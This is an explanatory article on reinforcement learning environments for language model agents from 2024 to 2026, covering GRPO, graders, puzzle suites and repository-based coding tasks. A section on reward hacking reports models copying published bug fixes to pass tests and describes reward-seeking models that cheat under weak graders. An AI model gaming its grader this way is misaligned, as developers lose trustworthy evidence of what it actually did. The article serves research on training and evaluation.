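# Diversity of reinforcement learning environments for language model agents, 2024 to 2026

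## What is a reinforcement learning environment for a language model?

A reinforcement learning environment for a language model is a program that gives the model tasks, responds to its actions and returns a score, called a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus.

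In early 2024, an environment for a language model usually meant a fixed set of math questions and a way to score the answers. By late 2026, developers were training models on collections of puzzles, code repositories, terminals, websites and simulated offices. Some developers hold that this breadth makes a model more general, meaning more capable at tasks it hasn't seen. Some also hold that it makes the model less likely to pick up narrow tricks, which is a claim about what the model is trying to achieve. A model can become much more competent in unfamiliar settings without any change in what it pursues there, so evidence for one claim is not enough to establish the other.

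### From rollout to reward

The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns probabilities to what comes next given everything in its context. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for an agent, a model that acts over several turns. The agent receives an instruction $u$. At each step $t$, it produces an action $a_t$, which combines written reasoning with a command to the environment, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the command's output. This repeats until the task ends or the agent runs out of turns. One complete attempt, consisting of the instruction followed by each action and its resulting observation, is a *rollout*, written $\tau$.

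At the end of an episode, the environment returns a reward $R(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward. The simplest case is a plain math question, where the model takes one action and has nothing to observe.

The part of the environment that produces the reward is the *grader*, or verifier. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader was a second neural network trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe, replaced that network with a verification function and called the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The function compares a math answer with the known one, or checks that a response obeys a stated constraint, and returns yes or no. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar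 checks for other domains: proof assistants for formal logic, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses for games.

RLVR is attractive because it has no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. According to the same guide, the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without being correct. But writing a check that no wrong solution can pass is hard for any task more complex than arithmetic. Large training runs also do not rely on programmatic checks alone. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage that sends each environment's samples to its own verifier or reward model.

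A widely used method for turning rewards into changes in the model is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops the extra network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task, scores them all and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The *advantage* of rollout $i$, whose reward is $r_i$, is

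$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable.

If a model attempts a task eight times, passing twice (reward 1) and failing six times (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt in sixteen passes, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rarer success has a stronger effect on the model. If all attempts pass or all fail, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula that adds a small floor under the denominator to avoid division by zero in these groups. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its model series,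 describes a sampler that discards these groups. A task is therefore useful only while the model passes on some attempts and fails on others, and the number of useful tasks in a large collection can fall as the model improves.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training makes every step in a passing rollout more likely, whether or not it helped. The advantage is calculated only from rewards, so a rollout that tricks the grader gets the same advantage as a genuine solution with the same score. That advantage is large on hard tasks, where few rollouts pass.

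### The parts of an environment in one coding task

Suppose a developer wants to build a training task from a report that the date parser in an open-source calendar library rejects 29 February in leap years. The instruction is the text of the report. The starting state is a copy of the repository from just before the maintainers fixed the bug, inside a *sandbox*, an isolated container that resets to the same state for every rollout. The tools let the model read and edit files and run programs.

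The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment that supplies the tools, the prompt format and the memory. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes it as the program that assembles the context for each call to the model, carries out the model's tool requests and feeds the results back. A developer can swap the harness without changing the model's parameters. For example, a model might work on the same broken parser through a harness with a dedicated editing command or through one that offers only a raw shell.

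The grader runs tests on the repository as the model left it. *Fail-to-pass* tests check that the bug is fixed; in this example, one of them would parse 29 February 2024. *Pass-to-pass* tests check that behavior that worked before still works, such as the rejection of 30 February. Without them, the model could pass by making the parser accept everything. Before a task with a known fix enters training, the pipeline in *MiMo-V2.6* confirms that the fail-to-pass tests fail and the pass-to-pass tests pass on the starting state, and that both pass once the fix is applied. It repeats the runs eight times to remove tests with inconsistent results.

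*UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, puts the same requirement in general form. If $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the starting state and $\mathcal{E}^*$ a reference state in which the task is complete, the grader must satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

This condition is necessary but weak, because it specifies the grader's verdict for only two of the states the model might reach. If the suite tests only the year 2024, a parser with a special case for that one date passes, even though it will fail for users in 2028. *UI-Mate* therefore has a separate refinement stage to check whether the grader tests what the instruction requires or only agrees with the reference solution.

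*INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes environments as software modules that load their own data and resources, run the loop between model and environment until a stopping condition is met, and compute the reward from one or more weighted functions. The reward for the calendar task might use the tests alone, or combine them with a smaller score for the quality of the patch.

### Where environments can differ

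Some papers define "environment" more narrowly than others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the possible states, the available actions and the rules that lead from one state to the next. The reward, the starting state and the time limit belong to the *task*, so the same maze can be used for different tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling or avoiding traps. People who train language models more often use a broader definition that includes the task. *The Training Grounds* (Hanchung Lee, 2026) defines an environment as a task distribution, a harness, a verifier, a way of managing state and a configuration. A developer can vary these parts more or less independently, and it helps to separate five levels.

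| Level | What changes | Variation on the calendar task |
|---|---|---|
| Task instance | The particulars of one problem | A different bug in the same library |
| Task family | The kind of problem | Adding a feature instead of fixing a bug |
| Domain | The subject and the knowledge it demands | Financial filings instead of software |
| Interface and harness | Observations, tools, prompt format, memory | A graphical editor instead of a shell |
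| Grader | How a result becomes a reward | A language model that reads the patch instead of tests that run it |

Task instances are the easiest thing to vary, particularly through *procedural generation*, in which a program produces instances from random parameters. *Domain randomization* is random variation intended to stop the policy from depending on some feature. *Environment scaling* means increasing the number of distinct environments, rather than the number of tasks in each. The *environment mix* is the set of environments in one training run and each one's share of the training.

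The levels also matter for testing. Xi and colleagues distinguish new tasks of a different difficulty in a familiar environment from environments that differ in background knowledge, observations and available actions. A *held-out environment* is one that developers kept out of training entirely. A high score on new bugs in familiar repositories, through a familiar harness, is evidence only that the model can handle new tasks in an environment it already knows.

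Developers now deliberately vary the harnesses they use in training. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that a model trained in a single harness may tie its problem-solving to that harness's details, so Xiaomi's team built many small harnesses from one minimal loop with interchangeable parts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes a diverse set of harnesses for the same purpose. Both reports focus here on capability, meaning whether the model still works when the tools look different.

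Tasks can vary while the method of grading stays the same. A mix could hold ten thousand bugs from a thousand repositories in twenty programming languages and grade every fix by running unit tests. The mix would be diverse by most counts, but a model that learned to pass tests without doing the work would be rewarded throughout it. The professional-workflow tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* come close to this pattern, although they span thousands of environments with different files and software. Code checks facts such as database values, but a single language model, an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 itself, judges the open-ended parts during training. Any systematic error in its judgments would be common to all those environments. A claim that a mix is diverse is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the level at which the mix varies, such as tasks or graders.

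### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Training can go wrong because the reward is flawed, or because the reward is right and the training data still leave the goal ambiguous.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the underlying gap with two functions. The function $r^*$ represents what the developers want, which nobody can observe directly, and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward used in training, whether it comes from human labels, AI labels or a program. Where the two rank a pair of outputs differently, training can push the model toward the worse one. In the repository-repair tasks of *MiMo-V2.6*, for example, models repeatedly found the published fix for a bug and copied it, so the tests passed even though the models had not worked out the repair from the bug report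 and the code. The problem extends beyond test scores. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as one source of recent trouble with their agents.

*Goal misgeneralization* can occur even with a flawless grader. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations despite correct feedback in training. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $j + o - 6$ by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example contained exactly two unknowns. When given $6 + 2$, which has none, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were all correct, but they fitted a *proxy goal* of asking at least one question before answering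 as well as they fitted the intended goal of asking only for what is missing.

The definition is broad enough to cover Gopher's case, although Gopher learned this from a prompt, without any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a game agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end.

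These cases differ from ordinary failure because the model still acts competently. If Gopher had produced gibberish at $6 + 2$, it would have shown a limit of capability and nothing about goals. Shah and colleagues say a model has a "goal" if its behavior is consistent with pursuing something. They do not claim that the model represents the goal internally or wants to reach it.

Reward hacking and proxy goals need different fixes. A developer can in principle find reward hacking during training by comparing what the grader accepted with what the task required, and then fix the grader. This comparison doesn't reveal a proxy goal, because the model does the right thing in every training task. A developer can expose a proxy goal only in a situation where it leads to different behavior than the intended goal, and removing it may require training data that include such situations. More varied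 tasks could provide them, but would not by themselves fix a grader that accepts wrong answers.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together in practice, when the reward is imperfect and the model also generalizes badly from it. A model might learn from weak tests that passing tests is what counts, and carry that over to work that has no tests. A model may also be *reward-seeking*, meaning that it chooses its actions according to what it believes the grader will reward. Such a model does honest work under a sound grader but cheats under a weak one, so a record of high rewards isn't enough to distinguish it from a model that cares about the task.

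### From math datasets to environment collections

In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* applied reinforcement learning to about 144,000 questions related to two math datasets, GSM8K and MATH, with 64 attempts at each question. *Tulu 3* added instructions with checkable constraints that November. By December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) described single training runs that covered math, science, competitive coding, software engineering, search, chat and tool use together. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), in April, listed 21 environments and 37 datasets, including a suite of generated reasoning puzzles. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, in June, reported that as environments multiply, each domain contributes fewer samples to a batch, which weakens its signal. NVIDIA therefore also trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers for the general one. By October, *MiMo-V2.6* had thousands of environments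 for professional workflows alone, and each training step used about 25,000 rollouts. The research group Epoch AI interviewed people in the field and also found that math and coding came first, with significant growth now in office work such as filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets. The environment counts are not directly comparable, because the 21 in *Nemotron 3 Super* are broad kinds of task, such as formal proof or terminal use, while the thousands in *MiMo-V2.6* are individual workspaces, each with its own files and simulated software.

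## How do procedurally generated reasoning tasks work?

A developer who wants more environments can start with puzzles, because one short program can generate as many as training needs and another can grade them. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, define such an environment as

$$E = (I, \mathcal{P}, R)$$

The input template $I$ is the wording of the task with blanks. The problem generator $\mathcal{P}$ is a program that fills the blanks with random values, and the verifier $R$ is a program that scores the model's answer. A difficulty level $d$, a whole number from 0 upward, controls how hard the problems are. The paper's collection, RLVE-Gym, contains 400 such environments.

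### From a random list to a reward

The template of RLVE-Gym's sorting environment is a request to put a list of numbers in ascending order and write the result on one line. The length $N$ of the list grows roughly as $3 \times 1.1^d$, which gives three numbers at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about twenty at level 20. Suppose that at level 10 the generator produces the list 41, 7, 88, 23, 5, 62, 19, 30. The verifier sorts the same list with an ordinary program and compares the two results position by position. If $x$ is the number of positions that match, the reward is

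$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is not a readable list} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the list has the wrong length} \\ (x/N)^{10} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the model swaps 19 and 23, six of the eight positions match and the reward is $0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$. If it leaves a number out, the reward is −0.5. The tenth power keeps near misses far below a correct answer but still ranks them above worse attempts. In GRPO-style training, the model can therefore learn even from a group of attempts that are all wrong, as long as some are worse than others. But the same mistake lowers the reward less in a longer list, where swapping two neighbors among twenty numbers still earns $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

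Zeng and colleagues use their environments to teach reasoning, so they do not let the model run code, even for a task like sorting a list. Pupils learn to multiply by hand for a similar reason, even though they own calculators. Many of the environments adapt problems from programming competitions, but the model has to work out what the program would print instead of writing the program as the original contestants did.

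### Why checking can be easier than solving

The sorting verifier solves the problem itself, which it can do because it runs code and the model does not. For harder problems, this would be slow or impossible. Many environments instead check the model's solution directly, which can be much easier than finding one.

A Sudoku generator works backward from the answer. It takes a complete valid grid, shuffles it by swapping rows or columns and relabeling digits, and then blanks out random cells. The verifier checks only that the completed grid obeys the rules, so it doesn't need to solve the puzzle, and it accepts every valid solution if there are several. A verifier that compares answers with one stored solution can reject other correct answers. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this happened in two task families in the puzzle suite Enigmata.

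A Hamiltonian path visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. Finding one is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all large graphs. The generator puts the vertices in a random order and draws an edge from each to the next, which guarantees that at least one Hamiltonian path exists. It then adds random extra edges. The verifier checks whether each step of the model's route follows an edge. If $x$ of the $N-1$ steps do, the reward is $(x/(N-1))^5$. On a graph with ten vertices, a route with one nonexistent edge is invalid but still earns $(8/9)^5 \approx 0.55$, more than half of the full reward.

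The integration environment also starts from the answer. The generator builds a random function such as $F(x) = x \sin x$, differentiates it and shows the model only the derivative, $\sin x + x \cos x$. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the given derivative, so $x \sin x + 3$ is also correct. The generator starts from the answer because differentiation is mechanical, unlike integration, and picking the derivative at random could produce a problem with no answer in elementary functions.

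He, Weir and colleagues (2026) tested how much this asymmetry helps training in *ReSyn*. They had a language model create reasoning problems and compared three ways of grading answers to them: with a verifier the model wrote, with reference answers it computed by writing and running code, and with reference answers it reasoned out in text. They used each version to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a benchmark of 23 reasoning tasks. The model's score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% with verifiers, 74.9% with answers computed by code and 68.8% with answers reasoned out in text. Running code therefore gave much better supervision than reasoning in text, but checking answers without solving the problem added only 0.3 percentage points more. Easy checking may matter more for problems that no available program can solve.

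### Adaptive difficulty

To stop problems from becoming too easy as the model improves, RLVE keeps a separate range of difficulty levels, from $\ell$ to $h$, for each environment and moves it upward during training:

1. Both $\ell$ and $h$ start at 0, the easiest level.
2. For each new problem, RLVE picks an environment at random and then a level at random between that environment's $\ell$ and $h$.
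3. It counts the rollouts at the top level $h$: $b$ attempts, of which $a$ are correct.
4. Once $b$ reaches a minimum, by default eight times the number of rollouts per problem, it checks whether $a/b$ is at least 0.9. If so, $h$ rises by one. In either case, both counters return to zero.
5. If the range now covers more than four levels, $\ell$ rises so that it covers exactly four.

The last step creates a sliding window. A model that has reached $h = 6$ on sorting trains on levels 3 to 6, and if it passes the next check, it moves to levels 4 to 7. Without the window, the range would keep growing and the model would spend a growing share of its training on problems it had already mastered. The model has already reached 90% accuracy on three of the four levels in a full window, but these levels still produce groups with mixed results. If each of 16 attempts had an independent 90% chance of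 success, all 16 would succeed only about 19% of the time. The range never moves back down, even if the model gets worse.

Zeng and colleagues compared this procedure with fixed ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, separately on sorting and on multiplication. In multiplication, a higher level means numbers with more digits. The runs with fixed ranges drew levels evenly from 0 to 1, 0 to 20 or 0 to 100. The researchers tracked the share of problems on which the model's attempts received different rewards.

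With levels 0 to 1, this share eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered every problem available, and learning stopped. With a high upper limit, the share stayed above zero but well below that of the adaptive run, and the model did worse both on new problems of the same kind and on 50 held-out environments. The range from 0 to 100 is an extreme comparison, since by the length formula a sorting problem at level 50 has about 350 numbers. The range from 0 to 20 is a fairer comparison, and it had an advantage because the test problems of the same kind came from those levels. The adaptive run still matched or beat it on those problems.

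A developer with one environment could find a good fixed difficulty range by trial and error. This becomes impractical with hundreds, because level 5 in one environment may be far harder than level 5 in another. When the team trained four models on 256 environments together, the top level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave consistently worse results than using adaptive ranges, but the comparison did not include fixed ranges tuned separately for each environment.

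Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found a similar benefit with a simpler rule. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to spell words backward, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. This model learned faster than one that saw all lengths from the start, and ended up better even on the longest words.

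### How people and models build the suites

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 problem generators and their verifiers. Some settings change a problem's difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph, while others change its structure or only its presentation, such as the names of variables. For *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote generators for 33 logic tasks and took data for two more from existing sources. They used other models to set the difficulty limits, with the upper limit for each task at the hardest setting where DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini could solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model never solved any problems in eight of the tasks, even after they lowered the difficulty for it, so they removed those tasks from its training set.

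*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces 36 puzzle tasks in seven categories. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists the categories as arithmetic, ciphers, graphs, grids, logic, search and sequential puzzles.

*TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to images with 520 environments. One of them picks two angles of a triangle, computes the third, and draws the triangle with the third corner marked as unknown. At the highest of its ten difficulty levels, finding the answer takes a four-step chain of deductions. The program determines the answer before it draws the picture, so the verifier never has to interpret an image. TRON raises the difficulty using a rule adapted from RLVE.

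Writing hundreds of environments by hand is slow, and Zeng and colleagues tried using frontier language models to write them. In these preliminary trials, they found it hard to keep quality high without human intervention. The prompts had to be unambiguous, the generators had to produce valid and varied problems efficiently, and the verifiers had to handle the many forms an answer can take. The models also had difficulty designing tasks that are easy to check but hard to solve, which usually takes expert knowledge. The team concluded that engineering all 400 environments by hand had been worth the effort.

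He and colleagues relied on heavy filtering instead. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and had it write eight environments for each. The same model then judged the code and the wording of the questions. It could revise a failed environment once, and the researchers discarded any that failed again. They also dropped any environment in which the model's success rate did not fall significantly as the difficulty setting rose. About half, or 418, survived. Because a single model wrote, judged and test-solved the environments, a mistake it could not recognize might pass every stage.

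Other teams have also automated task creation and added their own checks. *AutoLogi* (2025) used models such as GPT-4 to write logic puzzles and the functions that check the answers, but about 3% of the verdicts were still wrong. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* expanded 400 task families to 953 and filtered out faulty tasks by having independent agents solve each problem by writing and running code.

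Human authors also make mistakes. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) audited two of the older suites and confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and nine SynLogic generators. SynLogic's generator for futoshiki, a number grid with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, chose each sign at random without checking the solution. With the default four signs, only one stored solution in sixteen should satisfy all of them. One Reasoning Gym verifier gave full credit for any non-empty answer, so a model could earn the reward without learning the task.

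Sileo and colleagues built their own suite, Reasoning Core, whose 50 generators supply examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce a given answer. The suite's verifiers can also be used for reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the model makes no attempts and receives no reward, so it has no grader to exploit.

| Suite | Size | Domain | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
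| Reasoning Gym | Over 100 generators | Math, algorithms, logic, games | Hand-written |
| SynLogic | 35 tasks | Logic puzzles | Hand-written generators for 33 tasks, existing data for two |
| Enigmata | 36 tasks | Puzzles in seven categories | A generator and a rule-based verifier for each task |
| RLVE-Gym | 400 environments | Algorithms, math, optimization, puzzles | Hand-written, many from programming competitions |
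| ReSyn | 418 environments | Algorithms, logic, spatial reasoning | Written and filtered by a language model |
| TRON | 520 environments | Visual math, diagrams, space, patterns, counting | Programs written with some AI coding help, then audited |
| Reasoning Core | 50 generators | Math, logic, planning, code, tables | Designed for supervised training, with model and human audits |

### What training on the suites achieved

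Zeng and colleagues report that training on RLVE-Gym improved performance on outside benchmarks and that adding environments also helped. The other suites also improved models, though by very different amounts.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. Its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it rose from 76.2% to 76.7%, a gain smaller than the standard error. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1 points on MATH after training on the same kinds of tasks, so the effect depends heavily on the starting model. In a separate test of transfer between categories, training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 24% to 53%, but training on algebra slightly lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles.

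Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base on math and coding problems, with and without SynLogic, for the same number of steps. Adding SynLogic raised the score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a harder successor to BBH, from 18.5% to 28.6%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, since they modeled some of SynLogic's tasks on BBEH. The gain was 2.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that looks much less like SynLogic's puzzles.

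ReSyn raised the model's score on BBH from 65.9% to 75.2% and also improved its results on math benchmarks, including a rise from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K. Its score on BBEH rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 13.1%. ReSyn also compared different numbers of environments while holding the total at about 16,000 problems. The model scored 75.2% on BBH with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25. The largest collection did best, but 25 environments beat 100, so the results don't show a steady benefit from variety.

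*Scaling the Scaling Logic* used an automated process to evolve new versions of Enigmata's puzzles and compared them with the originals. With the same amount of data, the evolved puzzles led to a BBH score 5.5 points higher. This suggests that the structure of the puzzles matters as well as their number.

TRON raised the average score of three vision-language models across ten benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points. Yang and colleagues also trained one of these models on a single category of environments at a time. Its average rose from 52.6% to 55.2% with training on all five categories, and to 54.6% with training on diagrams alone. Diagrams alone therefore produced most of the average gain, although the full mix had the best overall score.

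Sileo and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B-Base on a supervised mixture after replacing a fifth of it with Reasoning Core examples. The model's score on DROP, a benchmark of reading questions that often need counting or arithmetic, rose from 33.1 to 41.7. Its scores on three other reasoning benchmarks improved by 0.6 to 1.7 points. On tasks such as finding a path through a graph, training the model on all the steps of a correct algorithm worked less well than training it on the short answer alone. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the same puzzles would improve the much larger models of late 2026.

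### What a generator can and cannot vary

A generator can supply an unlimited number of task instances, and some generators also vary the rules. Reasoning Core's planning generator creates new rules for each problem, including which actions exist, what they require and what they change. A model therefore cannot succeed by memorizing the rules of one puzzle.

The interface varies much less. In most of these tasks, the model reads a short text, reasons and gives one final answer. TRON adds an image to the text. The model rarely has tools to call or files to edit, and nothing in the environment changes in response to its actions. RLVE-Gym deliberately excludes code execution. Fixing the leap-year bug in the calendar library would not fit this format, because the model would need to explore a repository, change it and run it.

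The graders use different scoring rules, but nearly all of them are programs that test a final answer against a formal criterion. These programs cannot grade work that lacks such a criterion, such as creative writing and in-depth research, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work. The training results above all measure accuracy, so they are evidence about the models' capabilities and not their goals. Sileo and colleagues also caution that their evaluation does not establish any improvement on open-ended tasks or real-world agent work.

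## How are varied tool and software environments built?

In an environment for agents, the model acts many times, and each action can change what it has to work with afterward. A reasoning puzzle, by contrast, ends once the model answers. For example, a customer might ask an online shop to cancel the one order that has not shipped. The model looks up the customer, lists the orders, checks their status and calls a cancellation tool. If it cancels the wrong order, that order stays canceled for the rest of the rollout. At the end, the grader can inspect the shop's database instead of relying on the model's final message.

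*AgentGym-RL* (2025) presents a framework for training agents on tasks like this. Besides the actions, observations and reward of any rollout, its definition of a multi-turn task includes the environment's state $s_k$, which each action $a_k$ changes through a transition function $\mathcal{T}$:

$$s_{k+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_k, a_k)$$

The observation a model receives after an action may reveal little about the new state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file, for example, can change the state without producing any informative output.

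Every tool or software environment needs working software, starting data, tools and a grader. Developers generally have to write the application's logic, initial states and graders separately for each environment, which *Terrarium* (2026) gives as the reason broad coverage is expensive. The main construction methods differ in where they get these parts.

### From a bug fix to a training task

Public code repositories already contain most of what a software task needs. In the earlier calendar example, the maintainers fixed the leap-year bug in a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, turn such pull requests into tasks automatically:

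1. The pipeline splits the pull request into a solution patch, which changes the parser, and a test patch, which adds the new tests.
2. An agent builds the sandbox. It tries to install the library and everything the library depends on, reads the error messages and tries again until the test suite runs.
3. The pipeline runs the whole suite with only the test patch applied, and again with the solution patch added. It keeps the task if this yields at least one fail-to-pass test.
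4. Three language models judge whether the user's report is clear enough to work from, and the task survives only if all three agree that it is.
5. The pipeline repeats the test runs three times and drops the task if the results vary.

Very few pull requests become tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. About 8.6 million included tests, and 805,598 of those also linked to an issue, the report of the problem. Dropping less promising repositories left 583,809, of which only 41,349 yielded a working sandbox with a fail-to-pass test. The final collection has 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages. Model calls for the installation agent cost only about $1,900. Building the sandboxes took roughly 26,400 hours of machine time, and they occupy 26 tebibytes of storage.

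During training, the model receives the issue and the unfixed repository, while the new tests stay hidden. When it finishes, a careful pipeline grades its edits in a fresh sandbox. The pipeline in *Train What You Deploy* (2026) creates this sandbox from the same image as the original, applies the model's edits and runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests there. Only edits to the repository carry over, so the model would gain nothing by tampering with the test program or leaving a process running.

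*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scaled this approach up to 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 repositories. For each pull request, a builder agent writes a grading script that may run the maintainers' tests or new ones the agent writes. The agent can switch the repository between its broken and fixed states to test and revise the script. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among three agents, one each for the sandbox, the tests and the problem description, and produced 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories.

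Requiring an issue for every task rules out most pull requests. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore released another 120,000 tasks for which a language model wrote the problem statement from the pull request. Writing statements this way risks giving away the answer. In a check of 509 of them, 23% revealed some implementation detail that the reference description did not, and 2.4% explicitly revealed the solution.

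These collections vary the code, the bug and the programming language, but the model always edits a repository and the grader always runs a script. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "environment scaling" for changes in the rules of interaction, such as the available actions, their effects or the feedback. They would count much of the variation in these collections as more tasks, not more environments. By that standard, 807,693 repository snapshots could contain less variety than a few hundred applications with different tools.

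### Reusing benchmarks and coding problems

The framework in *AgentGym-RL* gets its variety from existing benchmarks. It covers five scenarios: websites (WebArena), questions that need a search engine, a text-based crafting game (TextCraft), instructions in a grid world (BabyAI) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). Each runs as a separate server and accepts the same requests to return the current observation, list the available actions, perform an action or reset the environment. A developer can therefore add another scenario without rewriting the training code.

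The five differ in their states, actions and rewards, so the variety is real, but the number of good benchmarks limits how many environments this method can supply. A benchmark used for training also can no longer serve as a held-out environment.

Long tasks can make training unstable. In the search scenario, a limit of ten turns allowed deeper exploration but often led to collapse, with the model repeating useless actions. A limit of five turns kept training stable but capped performance. The framework's training method therefore starts with a low turn limit and raises it in stages.

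*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) converts coding problems, which are far more plentiful than benchmarks, into tool-use environments. One problem asks for a program that finds the number closest to a target in a sorted list. In the CodeGym version, the model finds the number by calling tools instead of writing a program, and it cannot see the list directly. One tool returns the list's length and the target, another returns the number at a given position, and a third submits the answer.

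Suppose the hidden list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8. The model retrieves the list's length, 5, and then the middle number, 9. It then checks the earlier positions, finds 2 and 5, and submits 9 for a reward of 1. A model that uses the sorted order can skip most positions in a longer list, so the task rewards a sensible search strategy as well as correct tool calls.

A language model does the conversion by extracting reusable steps from an existing solution and rewriting them as tools. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that need 10 to 256 tool calls in environments with at least four tools, and dropped any that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved more than once in four attempts. This left about 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 task configurations. The closest-number example is too simple to qualify. The tools and logic vary widely, but the grader always compares one submitted answer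 with the original program's output.

### Writing the tools, databases and users with a language model

Much office work has no public repository or benchmark. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent the applications. Given 100 popular domain names as seeds, the model proposed 1,000 scenarios in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks that a user might want done, then a database to support them, sample records, and a set of tools with their code. Writing the tasks first keeps the software small, because the model adds a table or a tool only if some task needs it. When a component failed to run, the pipeline returned the error message to the model so it could try again.

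The average environment has 35 tools, 18.5 database tables and about 2,000 lines of code. Model fees were $57 per 100 samples, or less than a dollar per environment. Other collections of this kind are smaller. *EnvSched* (2026) lists 85 environments in EnvFactory and 191 in EnvScaler.

Code compares the database before and after each rollout, and a language model grades the rollout using this comparison and the record of the agent's actions. It returns one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. Wang and colleagues decided against grading by code alone because synthetic software has faults, such as timeouts and incomplete updates, and a rigid check can count these as the agent's errors. The drawback is that the whole collection depends on a language model's judgment.

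Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, start from real tool definitions instead of invented ones, and turned them into about 422 working environments with 4,438 tools. They build tasks backward from the solution, much as a Sudoku generator does:

1. A language model draws a graph of which tools depend on which. A booking tool, for example, might need a flight number from a search tool.
2. An algorithm picks among the tools that have no unmet requirements. Each pick unlocks others, so later steps build on earlier ones.
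3. The pipeline fills in the arguments from the database, which gives a complete sequence of correct calls, the "golden trace".
4. A language model writes the user requests that this sequence would satisfy.

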